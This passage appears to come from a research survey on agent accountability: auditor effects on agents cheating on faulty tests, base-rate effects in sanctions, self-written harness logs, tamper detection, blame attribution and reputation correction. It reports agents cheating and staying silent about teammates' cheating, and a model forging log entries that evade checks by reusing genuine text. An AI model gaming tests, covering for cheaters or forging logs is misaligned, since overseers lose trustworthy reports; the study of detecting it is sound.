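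| Fourth member | Cheating, no auditor mentioned | Cheating, auditor mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted cheating | 70.0% | 62.4% |
| Stayed silent | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| Reported the problem | 59.0% | 52.4% |

Cheating was about six percentage points lower on average in teams that expected an auditor. This is only weak evidence of deterrence, because Ozer and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory and the auditor was supposed to read the chat, not the code.

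The instructions also told agents not to discuss their tasks in the chat. Mentioning the auditor roughly doubled the share that discussed them anyway, from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report problems to.

Expecting an auditor made little difference to whether agents reported a cheating teammate. In teams whose fourth member admitted to cheating, 31.0% of agents that expected an auditor mentioned the cheating in their final report, compared with 29.0% of the others. This difference of four agents out of 210 was not statistically significant. The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the cheating at least 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 87% of the time. No other model exceeded 20%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had nothing to report because it never opened the chat.

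The prompt mentioned no penalty, and none of the agents had to decide whom to punish, so the experiment doesn't measure how logs change the shares of violators and innocent agents that are punished. To measure that, researchers would need to plant known violations, give logs to a random half of the punishers, and compare how often each half punishes violators and innocent agents.

### How many of the sanctioned are guilty

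Sanctions are fairer when they rarely punish the innocent, treat equal conduct equally, and give the accused a chance to respond. A log may improve one of these and worsen another. For example, if only some sellers keep logs, the logs could reduce mistakes overall but make penalties for the same conduct less equal.

The first sense depends heavily on how common violations are. If p is the share of sellers that break the rules, then

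share of sanctioned sellers who are guilty = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Suppose a marketplace with 1,000 sellers sanctions 80% of violators and 10% of innocent sellers. If 500 sellers break the rules, it sanctions 400 guilty sellers and 50 innocent ones, so 89% of those it sanctions are guilty. If only 50 sellers break the rules, it sanctions 40 guilty sellers and 95 innocent ones, and the guilty share drops to 30%. The error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are far more innocent sellers to make mistakes about.

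The table shows the guilty share at different levels of violation, with and without a log that cuts the false positive rate to 1%.

| Share of sellers that break the rules | Guilty share, 10% of innocents sanctioned | Guilty share, 1% of innocents sanctioned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% |
| 5% | 30% | 81% |
| 1% | 7% | 45% |

When one seller in 20 breaks the rules, a log that clears innocent suspects raises the share of sanctioned sellers who are guilty from 30% to 81%. A log that exposed every violator but cleared nobody would raise it only to 34%.

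When deterrence reduces violations, a larger share of sanctions can fall on innocent sellers. Suppose a marketplace sanctions 80% of violators and 10% of innocent sellers. If the share of sellers who commit violations falls from 20% to 5%, the share of sanctioned sellers who are guilty falls from 67% to 30%. A marketplace therefore needs stronger evidence for each sanction as its sellers become more honest.

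### Punishment on doubtful evidence

People sometimes punish others without strong evidence. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni had groups of four play ten rounds of a public goods game with the same payoffs as Teo's. Players saw figures for one another's contributions before deciding whom to punish. All the figures were correct in one version of the game, while in the others the software replaced 10% or 50% of them with random numbers.

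Even a 10% error rate is high under these rules. A player who contributes everything has a 27% chance per round that at least one of the other three players sees a lower figure, and a 96% chance that this happens at least once in ten rounds.

The players still punished, and they did so more often but more mildly as the figures became less accurate. With 10% errors, groups ended up about as well off as groups that could not punish, and with 50% errors they were worse off. If this pattern holds, an accurate log would lead to fewer but heavier punishments.

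Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, ran a longer game in which groups of three played 50 rounds. Each player put either all 20 tokens or none into the pot. In the version with errors, a contributor had a 10% chance of appearing in the public record as a free rider, but a free rider never appeared as a contributor. Each token spent on regular punishment took 3 from the target, and each spent on strong punishment took 6.

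| Punishment | Contribution, accurate record | Earnings, accurate record | Contribution, 10% errors | Earnings, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With errors, regular punishment more than doubled contributions, but the punishments cost more than the extra contributions brought in. The errors clearly reduced earnings under regular punishment, from 23.7 to 19.1. Players earned 22.0 without punishment, but the gap between that and 19.1 is less certain because a simple comparison of the groups could not rule out chance. Contributors who were punished unfairly were also less likely to contribute in the next round.

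Here too, the record became less reliable as behaviour improved. Under strong punishment, players contributed about 80% of the time, so for every 100 decisions the record would on average show 20 real free riders and 8 contributors wrongly marked as free riders. Under regular punishment, where players contributed about half the time, it would show 52 real free riders and only 5 mistakes.

Taking the decision to punish away from individuals may help. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that punishment by majority vote led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, whether or not the information was accurate. If three voters each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, a majority is wrong less than 3% of the time. But a vote can't correct a mistake in a log that all three have read. Third parties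 may also be more careful than the players themselves. In Baumann and Friehe's experiment, third parties' decisions to punish depended on the quality of the evidence but not on the size of the harm or the penalty.

Language models may be less ready to punish than people are. Several of the models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied in groups almost never punished anyone, even with accurate information. But models acting as auditors can be quick to blame. Arslan found that one false alarm led an auditor to name innocent parties.

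### Who writes the log

A marketplace that investigates Brightline could draw on several kinds of log, each with its own weakness.

| Log | Writer | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration record | Brightline's operator | What the agent was able to do | Nothing about what it did |
| Agent's own log | The software that runs the agent | Each step in detail | The accused side can leave things out |
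| Sealed log | The same software | That nobody has changed the entries since | The entries may have been false from the start |
| Gateway log | A mail or payment service | That a message or payment went through | Misses anything sent another way |
| Model provider's log | The company that hosts the model | What the model received and wrote | Nothing about the gloves themselves |
| Customer's or courier's log | The clinic or the courier | What arrived | The writer may have its own interest |

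Most agents keep only their own log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the harness, the software that writes the record and passes messages between the model and its tools.

A harness can produce a misleading log by leaving events out, even if every entry is true. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model requests three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, it omitted at least one reply that it had rejected for this or a similar reason, yet the logs looked complete.

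A log can be false even if it is sealed against later changes. A common seal is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code computed from the one before, so changing an entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues made one harness omit a reply from its log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain was intact in all 28 runs because the harness had sealed the false version.

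Self-written logs help people and models work out what went wrong. Three models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they read the logs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But the models overestimated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. They classified 87% to 96% of the passages they cited this way, when the true shares were 41% to 69%. A judge who reads such a log may therefore become more confident than the evidence justifies.

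### What a self-written log cannot prove

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) formally explains why more careful reading would not close this gap. A claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies the rule and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and how those records lead to a verdict. "Every refund above $100 that Brightline's agent paid in March had an employee's prior approval" could meet these requirements, but "Brightline's agent is honest" does not. The verdict on a checkable claim is that the records support it, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

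Suppose Brightline's log lists two large refunds in March, both approved. These may have been the only large refunds, or the agent may also have paid a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log would be the same in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict. If the claim is that every large refund was approved, "supported" would be wrong if there was a third refund and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they would also be the same in both cases. The payment company's log would distinguish the two cases, because it would include the third refund.

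A single refund without an approval contradicts the claim that every refund was approved, provided the log of approvals is complete, but supporting the claim requires evidence that covers every refund. Brightline's own log is therefore better evidence against Brightline than for it. If Northway falsely accuses Brightline of making secret refunds, Brightline needs someone else's record to clear itself, so independent logs protect innocent sellers as well as exposing guilty ones.

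Zhao also requires evidence that a person approved the specific action. An agent's log might contain a note that an employee clicked "confirm", but the agent wrote that note itself. A separate approval server could record who approved each refund, its amount and its recipient. That record still would not prove that the employee understood what they were approving.

A missing log entry does not prove guilt. In a worked example about a company's emails, Zhao describes a storage migration that destroyed an hour of approval records. No one can determine whether the agent had approval for an email in that hour, because the record of that approval may have been destroyed. In another case, the mail gateway recorded four emails but the agent's log contained three. The agent may have hidden the fourth, but a person could also have sent it from the same account.

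Treating gaps in the logs as undecidable gives guilty sellers a reason to delete their logs. Zhao would count a lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. But if a marketplace fines sellers $1,000 for an unapproved refund and $100 for a missing log, a guilty seller saves $900 by deleting the evidence. Raising the fine for a missing log to $1,000 would remove this advantage, but honest sellers whose disks fail would also have to pay it. Having someone else keep a copy of the log largely avoids this problem.

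Zhao proves these results for a simplified model in which the accused side may omit actions but never invents them, and independent records are always accurate. Zhao has not tested the method on real logs.

### Comparing two logs

Dai and colleagues tested an independent log. A separate program recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the processes the agent started and the files it changed. They then used simple rules to compare this log with the harness's own. An entry that appeared only in the independent log suggested that the harness's log had left something out, and one that appeared only in the harness's log suggested that it had been invented or changed.

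The researchers altered one entry in each of many logs to compare this method with careful reading. The table shows how often each method flagged altered and clean logs. The last column gives the result of the base-rate formula when one log in 20 is altered.

| Method | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged | Flagged logs that are really altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 34% |
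| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 10% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 16% |
| Comparison with an independent log | 95% | 0% | 70% to 100% |

If a marketplace punished sellers whenever one of these readers reported tampering, most of the sellers it punished would be honest. The last row combines tests on GPT-5.5 runs for which the researchers had fixed the comparison rules in advance. The comparison caught 116 of 122 alterations and raised no false alarms on 140 clean logs, though it did flag real gaps in SWE-agent's logs. With 140 clean logs, the actual false positive rate could still be about 2%, so the last figure is a range.

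To test whether a determined cheat could find gaps in the rules, the researchers gave a model the rules and had it make 100 attempts to insert a false entry in a log. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same log got past the original rules. A stricter version stopped all of the last 50 attempts, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

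A harness can also give the model false information, which will then appear in the independent record of the messages between them. The researchers tested this by changing failed test results to passes before the model received them. The record of processes still contained the exit code of each failed test program, which exposed all 11 false results.

The method assumes that whoever runs the independent log is honest. In a marketplace, Brightline's operator should not run it, because they could profit from altering both logs. The company that hosts the model is a better candidate. In the experiment, its stored copies of all 708 calls matched the independent log exactly. But messages to and from a model can't establish whether a box held 1,900 pairs of gloves or 2,000. The marketplace would need other evidence for that, such as a weight recorded by the courier.

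### Blame shared by several agents

A complete log can still leave it unclear who is to blame. Suppose Brightline's agent stores gloves in an overheated warehouse, the courier's agent then leaves them in a hot van, and either mistake alone would have ruined them. If the marketplace blames a business only when the gloves would have survived without its agent's mistake, it will blame neither Brightline nor the courier.

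*AUDITA* handles such cases by grading each agent's responsibility as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the number of other things that would have to change before the agent's conduct made a difference. For the gloves, k is 1 for each agent, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If it had taken both mistakes to ruin the gloves, avoiding either would have saved them, and each agent would have a responsibility of 1. The grades are not shares of the damage and need not add up to 1.

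An agent is found guilty only if it caused harm and broke a duty that was already on record, which can include a duty to step in. If Brightline follows every rule and its delivery still leads to harm, it is involved but not culpable. In simulations, changing the duties but not the facts reversed about 70% of the findings on guilt, so a marketplace should publish the duties it imposes before it judges anyone by them.

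The system was especially good at recognising accidents, and never named a culprit in 300 simulated ones that were nobody's fault. Language models acting as judges named someone every time, although their prompt offered "none" as an answer. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because the researchers defined the correct answers using the same kind of causal analysis as the system uses. Its advantage also depends on rerunning the incident. On a set of logs it could not rerun, it identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the judges.

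Signatures protect the analysis against forged entries. In the tests, forged messages failed the signature check and did not change the verdict. Without signatures, the same forgeries framed an innocent agent in all 450 cases. Deleted entries are harder to handle, so the system gives a range for each agent's responsibility, and this range always contained the true value. These protections assume that nobody has stolen an agent's signing key. The analysis also cannot detect coordination outside the recorded channel, though in simulations the blame it missed did not fall on other agents.

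### Unequal logs and the chance to answer

Sellers that behave the same way can face different penalties because one keeps better logs. In a hypothetical marketplace, two groups of 100 sellers each contain 10 violators. In the group with detailed logs, the marketplace sanctions 80% of violators and 1% of innocent sellers, which is 8 guilty sellers and about 1 innocent one. In the group with sparse logs, it sanctions 30% of violators and 10% of innocent sellers, which is 3 guilty sellers and 9 innocent ones.

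A seller that plans to cheat would prefer sparse logs, and an honest seller would prefer detailed ones. But if buyers look only at confirmed violations, the group with detailed logs will appear more than twice as dishonest as the group with sparse logs. The marketplace could require the same minimum log from every seller. It could also make random test purchases, which would measure cheating without relying on sellers' logs.

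Unequal logging can be accidental. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with their own independent record and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. An operator's logs could therefore have a gap that looks suspicious just because of the software the operator chose.

Even with better logs, Brightline would have a chance to answer an accusation only if it knew about the charge, could see the evidence, and had someone review its reply. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for such safeguards in 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources about agents. They found clear evidence of records of agents' actions in 37 sources, of independent checks in 4, and of a way to contest an action in 1. They chose sources rich in technical detail and did not look for undisclosed safeguards, so these counts do not measure how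 common the safeguards are in practice. The counts do suggest that developers have published far more about recording agents' actions than about handling disputes over them.

### Logging law and the case against logging everything

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act also requires the logs to be kept. According to Zhao, the logging requirement applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to products covered by Annex I. The EU set these dates in an amendment of July 2026.

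An agent that sells gloves would probably not count as high-risk. Even where Article 12 applies, it does not specify which records would settle a dispute or who should write them. An operator might therefore comply by keeping its own log, which can't prove that the record is complete.

Logging everything would put confidential information at risk. Brightline's logs might contain its customers' addresses, the price it offered each clinic and the agent's private instructions. A rival that obtained them could undercut Brightline or use them to fix prices, and a central store of such logs would attract thieves. Zhao recommends that an independent log contain only the fields needed for a verdict, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept.

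Logs can record less by storing a file's hash, a fingerprint like those for configurations, instead of the file itself. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway hashes each attachment, so an auditor can confirm which file the agent sent without the gateway keeping a copy. A plain hash does little to hide a simple value, such as the number of gloves in a box, because anyone could hash every likely number until one matched.

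Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each reader a different view of the same record, because a full log may expose sensitive data and a summary may omit evidence the accused needs. The clinic might see only its own order, while an adjudicator could open the complete log. But if the case against Brightline rests on the clinic's delivery records, the marketplace will have to show Brightline at least the entries for the disputed order so that Brightline can respond to them.

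## When a permanent record corrects an error and when it entrenches one

Suppose a marketplace blames a seller, Brightline, for a short delivery, and three weeks later the courier finds the missing box. Because the marketplace's record is append-only, it can add a note that clears Brightline but can't delete the original verdict. How much the mistake still matters depends on how buyers treat the two entries and how many of them left Brightline during those three weeks.

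### Two arguments about permanence

A permanent record can arguably correct errors because each new order adds evidence, so a few wrong entries count for less over time. Nobody can quietly remove evidence either, so an adjudicator who doubts a verdict can go back to the packing log, the courier's record and the accuser's own words, and judge the case again. Deleting a false complaint might also delete the material that shows it was false.

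The same wrong entry could instead become entrenched. Buyers who read it may order elsewhere, so the seller gets no chance to show that it is reliable. Other judges may treat the verdict as evidence and repeat it. After a while the repetitions would look like independent confirmation, and nobody would see a reason to reopen the case.

Both arguments assume that the entry stays, so permanence alone can't decide between them. They differ on other premises:

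| Premise | The error fades if | The error lasts if |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Some buyers keep ordering | Every buyer refuses the seller |
| Later verdicts | Each judge examines the facts | Judges copy earlier verdicts |
| The software | The record describes what is running now | The operator has since replaced it |
| The original evidence | It survives and someone re-examines it | It is lost, or nobody looks |
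| The correction | It reaches everyone who relied on the entry | Copies and memories keep the old version |

### Thirteen good orders

Whether a permanent record corrects an error depends heavily on new evidence. Suppose a marketplace uses the Beta score, which starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A reliable seller fills its first five orders correctly, but the marketplace wrongly records three as failures. The seller's score is then (1 + 2)/(2 + 5) = 3/7, or about 0.43, instead of the correct 6/7, or about 0.86.

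If buyers want a score of at least 0.8, the seller needs k more successes in a row, where

(3 + k)/(7 + k) ≥ 0.8.

The seller needs at least 13 successful orders in a row to raise its score from 3/7 to 16/20, or 0.8. How long this takes depends on how often clients order. If one client in ten orders despite the low score, 13 orders take about 130 encounters on average. If every client refuses sellers below 0.8, the score stays at 3/7 forever, even though 13 successful orders would correct it.

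Even reliable sellers occasionally fail, and at this threshold each real failure takes four more successes to offset. A seller that succeeds in a share p of its orders needs 13/(5p − 4) orders on average, provided p is above 0.8.

| Actual success rate | Orders needed | Encounters if one client in 10 orders | Encounters if one client in 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 130 | 1,300 |
| 95% | 17 | 173 | 1,733 |
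| 90% | 26 | 260 | 2,600 |
| 85% | 52 | 520 | 5,200 |

Giving low-rated sellers a chance does not let all of them back in. A seller with the same score of 3/7 but a true failure rate of 40% has only about a 0.3% chance of ever reaching 0.8. The trials therefore separate wrongly accused sellers from unreliable ones, which the record could not do after five orders.

Recovery is faster when buyers set different thresholds. If their minimum scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9, about 6% of buyers would accept the seller at its score of 3/7, and each success would make it acceptable to more of them. If it made no mistakes, the seller would reach 0.8 after about 42 encounters instead of 130. Nearly half of those 42 encounters would come before the first order. A marketplace that hides every seller below a single cutoff loses this advantage.

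A strict cutoff also gives honest sellers a reason to abandon their names. A newcomer starts at 0.5, so buyers must exempt sellers without a record from the cutoff, or nobody could start. The newcomer then needs three successes to reach 0.8, while the wrongly accused seller needs 13. If new names are free, the permanent record mainly harms innocent sellers that keep their old names.

A client that orders from a low-rated seller bears the risk alone, while every other client can use the resulting rating, so each would rather let another go first. The marketplace could place small test orders, but a good record on small orders is weak evidence about large ones. Letting old ratings fade wouldn't be enough either. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses a version of the Beta score for language-model negotiators in which old evidence fades after every episode, even one that brings no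 new evidence. Under such a rule, an excluded seller's score would drift back towards 0.5, which is still well short of 0.8.

### Suspicion that produces evidence

A buyer could respond to a seller's bad record by checking its work more carefully instead of refusing to deal with it, which would produce evidence that refusal prevents. Yujiao Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how language-model agents do this in a game where four agents must work out a four-part password. Each agent knows one part and can pay a coin to check another. An agent that submits a wrong password dies. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that made it reliable or unreliable.

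The table shows how many checks the agents made per game. The last column covers games in which the scripted teammate was right again after failing in the first game.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always reliable | Teammate failed once, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

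Sonnet ended up checking no more than if the failure had never happened. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked more than they did with a teammate that had never failed, but less than they did without any history. Gemini gave the teammate no credit for its reliable games. Each condition had only five or ten runs, and two smaller models barely learned to trust anyone.

The timing of failures mattered too. After two failures in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate's part of the password, compared with 24% after two failures far apart. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. A Beta score without fading doesn't depend on the order of failures, so it can recover faster than the trust of agents that read the full history. Three false failures in the first five orders may be especially damaging because they look like a pattern.

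The failures in this experiment were real, and nobody told the agents that an earlier judgement had been wrong. The agents also couldn't replace their teammate, whereas a suspicious buyer in a marketplace with five glove sellers can choose another seller.

### False votes on comment sites

In the best-known experiment on false ratings, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (*Social Influence Bias*, 2013) gave random comments on a news site a false upvote or downvote and tracked what later human readers did. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a site similar to Reddit.

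In the *Science* paper "Social Influence Bias" (Taylor 2013), a false upvote made another positive vote 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. False downvotes had no such lasting effect, because some readers corrected them while others added to them, and the two effects cancelled out in the long run.

This result, which seems encouraging for a falsely accused seller, did not hold on Reddit itself. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) added random votes to Reddit posts and comments between September 2013 and January 2014 and recorded each one's score four days after the vote. Excluding their own vote, a false downvote reduced final scores by an average of 37.4% for comments and 5.15% for posts. A false upvote raised post scores by 11.02% but had no clear effect on comments.

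The way the sites ranked comments may explain the difference. Reddit ranks comments by score and by default displays only the top 200, so a false downvote can hide a comment from the readers who would have corrected the vote. Glenski and Weninger say the site in the earlier experiment ranked comments by time alone, so a downvoted comment there kept its place. The comparison doesn't prove that ranking caused the difference, because the sites also differed in other ways, such as whether users had friends on them, and a few very popular comments strongly affect Reddit's averages.

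A market that excludes low-rated sellers is more like Reddit than the first site, but it makes a wrong rating even harder to correct. A reader can judge a downvoted comment for free by spending a few seconds reading it. The clinic has to buy a box of gloves and wait for it to arrive before it can dispute the seller's rating, so if all buyers avoid the seller, none of them will have grounds to dispute it.

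A market may correct false praise better than a comment site does, because praise brings in orders and orders reveal bad gloves. A poor seller that the marketplace wrongly credits with five successes would score 6/7, but if its next order failed, its score would drop to 0.75 and buyers with a minimum of 0.8 would leave. False blame is harder to undo, because the seller needs 13 good orders to recover. The market corrects false praise only if buyers can judge what they receive. Clients who can't tell whether they needed an expensive treatment may go along with a high rating, as the voters did.

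*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* distinguishes self-correcting processes, in which popularity eventually follows quality whatever the starting position, from self-reinforcing ones, in which an early mistake can permanently affect the ranking. Removing the chance to observe quality makes a market more self-reinforcing.

### Copied verdicts

New entries correct an old mistake only if they are based on something other than the mistake. If two buyers who have never dealt with the seller in the worked example each copy its three false failures as their own ratings, the record shows nine failures and three reviewers in agreement. The seller then needs 37 successes instead of 13.

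Language models appear prone to this kind of copying. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which AI judges moved their scores towards earlier ones they could see. Telling the judges to disregard the earlier scores did not remove the effect. But models don't follow every such signal. The same paper cites work by Lee and colleagues in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer.

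The paper's experiments tested whether judges notice outdated documents. Judges caught fewer of them when the record truthfully stated that it listed no replacement. A reputation record could mislead in a similar way. "No appeal on file" may only mean that the seller never learned of the verdict, but a judge could read it as a sign that the verdict is sound.

Agents don't reliably choose correct information even when they have it. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of agents tried to recover a fact from one another's testimony, some of it false. Of the agents that had only the true testimony after one round, 83% had picked up the false version by the next. Only 38% of those that started with the false version picked up the true one. Fewer than 45% of the agents that had both versions voted for the true one.

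Direct experience with an agent offers some protection against a mistaken record, as it did against false gossip in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. An agent judging a stranger has no such experience, so the marketplace could have it examine the evidence and commit to a verdict before seeing earlier ones. Software would have to withhold the earlier verdicts until then, because telling a model to ignore them may not work.

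### Accurate entries about replaced software

An accurate entry can also become misleading. Imagine a seller whose model failed 40 of its first 100 orders. The operator replaces the model, and the new one never fails. The score from those 100 entries is 61/102, or about 0.60, but it describes a model the seller no longer uses. The seller would need 103 successes in a row to reach 0.8, and a longer record with the same failure rate would require even more.

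The same inertia protects a seller that gets worse. If the old model filled all 100 orders and its replacement fails every time, the score stays at or above 0.8 through the first 24 failures. Exclusion comes too late because buyers keep trusting evidence about a different model.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes expiring the earlier evidence when the model changes, much as configuration binding would. An append-only record could instead keep that evidence and add an entry marking the change, so buyers can decide how much weight to give the older orders. But that works only if someone reports or detects the change, and an operator with a good record has little reason to report it.

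### Revocation and reply in ERC-8004

A wrong rating in the ERC-8004 registries can be revoked, which only adds a flag, or answered with a reply. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* gives the examples of an agent showing that it paid a refund and an analysis service labeling a rating as spam. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) included neither revocation nor replies.

Only the wallet that posted a rating can revoke it. If Northway lied about Brightline's gloves, it has no reason to revoke its rating, and the registry has no adjudicator who could overrule that rating. Buyers can leave Northway off their lists of trusted reviewers, but each buyer has to know to do so.

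An honest reviewer may also fail to revoke a mistaken rating. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that language models can retract their own wrong answers but seldom do, and that a model tends not to retract an answer it internally represents as correct. Those tests concerned factual answers, not ratings, but a buyer's agent that still believes the gloves were missing would presumably behave the same way. Revocation can help only after that agent learns of the courier's discovery and changes its belief.

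Even revoking every false report doesn't restore the seller's original score. If the reviewers in the worked example revoke all three false failures, two successes remain and the seller scores 3/4, so it needs one more successful order to reach 0.8. If the reviewers also post the three successes they should have recorded, the score returns to 6/7 at once.

Whether a revocation counts depends on the software that reads the registry.

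| Reader | Revoked ratings | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| The registry's own average | Left out | No effect |
| A program that reads every rating | Included unless the developer filters them | Only if the program fetches them |
| A copy of the average and count | Out of date until the next refresh | Lost |

The registry's built-in average skips revoked ratings, as Xiong and colleagues confirm, and so does the score in QuickNode's agent directory (2026). But developers who build their own tools have to remember to filter them out, and @erc8004/ui's *Full Documentation Bundle* warns that a component without the filter "will silently include retracted reviews". HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, a specification for importing ERC-8004 ratings into another scoring system, stores the average, the number of ratings and the time of the last update. Its example has no field for revocations or replies.

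Replies therefore have no effect on these averages. To take a reply into account, a buyer's agent would have to read it and decide whether to believe it. Few agents have replies from their owners. Xiong and colleagues found that owners had replied to reviews for 8.5% of registered agents on Base and for 0.0%, after rounding, on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain. Most agents on those two chains had no ratings, but even among rated agents the share can't have been much above 1%.

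A reply can also make things worse. If Brightline's agent writes its own replies, it might accept blame for a fault that never existed, as some agents did in the tests by Mao and colleagues. The registry would then keep the link to that reply permanently. An operator would be wise to have a person approve any reply that admits fault, or at least to have the reply checked separately against the logs.

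A false rating could also be hard to re-examine because the evidence that would disprove it could be lost. The registry permanently stores a rating's number, tags and revocation flag, but any evidence the reviewer supplied is in an outside file. The blockchain keeps a link to this file and usually a fingerprint of its contents. The fingerprint can show that the file was changed, but it can't restore a missing file.

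### Whether agents revise a reputation after a retraction

No published experiment appears to have shown language-model buyers a bad rating, retracted it, and measured whether they went back to the seller. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine parts of this question.

The closest study is *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested groups of agents that exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared, simulated web. Some agents promoted false claims, drawn from a set of 540, and published articles to support them. Honest agents that accepted a claim published their own articles, which others could find and treat as further evidence. In the worst case, 96.0% of honest agents accepted the claims.

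The researchers then silenced the agents that had spread the claims but left the articles and memories in place, and acceptance of the claims barely fell. This is like banning Northway from a marketplace for lying but leaving its accusations in circulation. Acceptance also stayed high in runs where honest agents never published anything, so their articles were not the only cause.

The interventions cut acceptance of the false claims from 84.4% to as little as 27.8%, though none eliminated the false beliefs. Refutations of the specific claim and corrections by the platform worked better than general precautions. The claims were about facts such as whether something belonged to a certain category, so the figures can't be applied directly to sellers. They do suggest that a marketplace should send a correction to everyone who may have relied on the original verdict, instead of just adding it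 to the record.

Agents that start with wrong information seldom correct themselves. In the group debates reported in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one in only 10% to 36% of cases. Being outnumbered by agents without the misinformation clearly helped them with only one of the three models.

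Language models can also be unaware of retractions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that models recognised only 12% to 18% of high-profile retracted articles as retracted. Those models had to rely on their training. A buyer's agent can look up the current record, but it may not do so if it already remembers a scandal.

An agent's memory creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. After reading the false verdict, the clinic's agent might note "avoid Brightline for urgent orders" and later build a list of approved sellers from its notes. Correcting the verdict changes neither the note nor the list. *PACMI* (2026) proposes tracking which conclusions depend on which memories, so that when a memory proves false, the agent can downgrade every conclusion that depends on it. In its tests, however, annotators supplied these links, and inferring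 them from an agent's ordinary notes remains to be done.

A direct test would need at least three groups of buyers. The first would see a seller with a clean record, the second would see the same seller with an accusation, and the third would see the accusation marked as revoked. If the third group ordered less than the first, the revoked accusation would still be hurting the seller. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which a later event makes a memory obsolete, suggests other things to measure. It separately tests whether an agent notices the change, rejects questions that assume the old state, and acts on the new one. A buyer's agent could pass the first of these tests by reporting that the accusation was withdrawn, but fail the last by still ordering from someone else.

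## What it costs to delete, expire or correct records

A marketplace can correct a bad entry on a seller's record if it is false, let it expire after a fixed time, give it less weight as it ages, or let the seller regain its standing through good conduct. The last three also help sellers that did cheat, and a seller that expects forgiveness has less reason to behave.

Suppose a clean record is worth $10,000 to Brightline. The deterrent is not the full $10,000, because honest sellers sometimes lose their clean records too. It is

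(true positive rate − false positive rate) × value of a clean record.

The table applies this formula to a marketplace that initially puts a bad mark on 80% of violators and 10% of compliant sellers.

| Policy | Violators left with a mark | Compliant sellers left with a mark | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 80% | 10% | $7,000 |
| Correct half of the false marks | 80% | 5% | $7,500 |
| Clear half of all marks at random | 40% | 5% | $3,500 |
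| Appeals that clear 80% of false marks and 10% of true ones | 72% | 2% | $7,000 |

Correcting errors in records gives sellers more reason to be honest, while clearing records at random halves the deterrent. The appeals process clears one guilty seller in ten, but it deters as well as never clearing any records because it also clears most innocent sellers. A marketplace can therefore use an appeals process that makes some mistakes.

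### Clearing true marks

Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, calculate how clearing marks affects incentives when every mark is true. In their model, each agent acts twice, once when young and once when old, with a different partner each time. An agent that defects against a cooperating partner gets a mark, which only its next partner sees. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns b, which is more than 1, and the cooperator loses ℓ, which is between 0 and 1 and varies from agent to agent.

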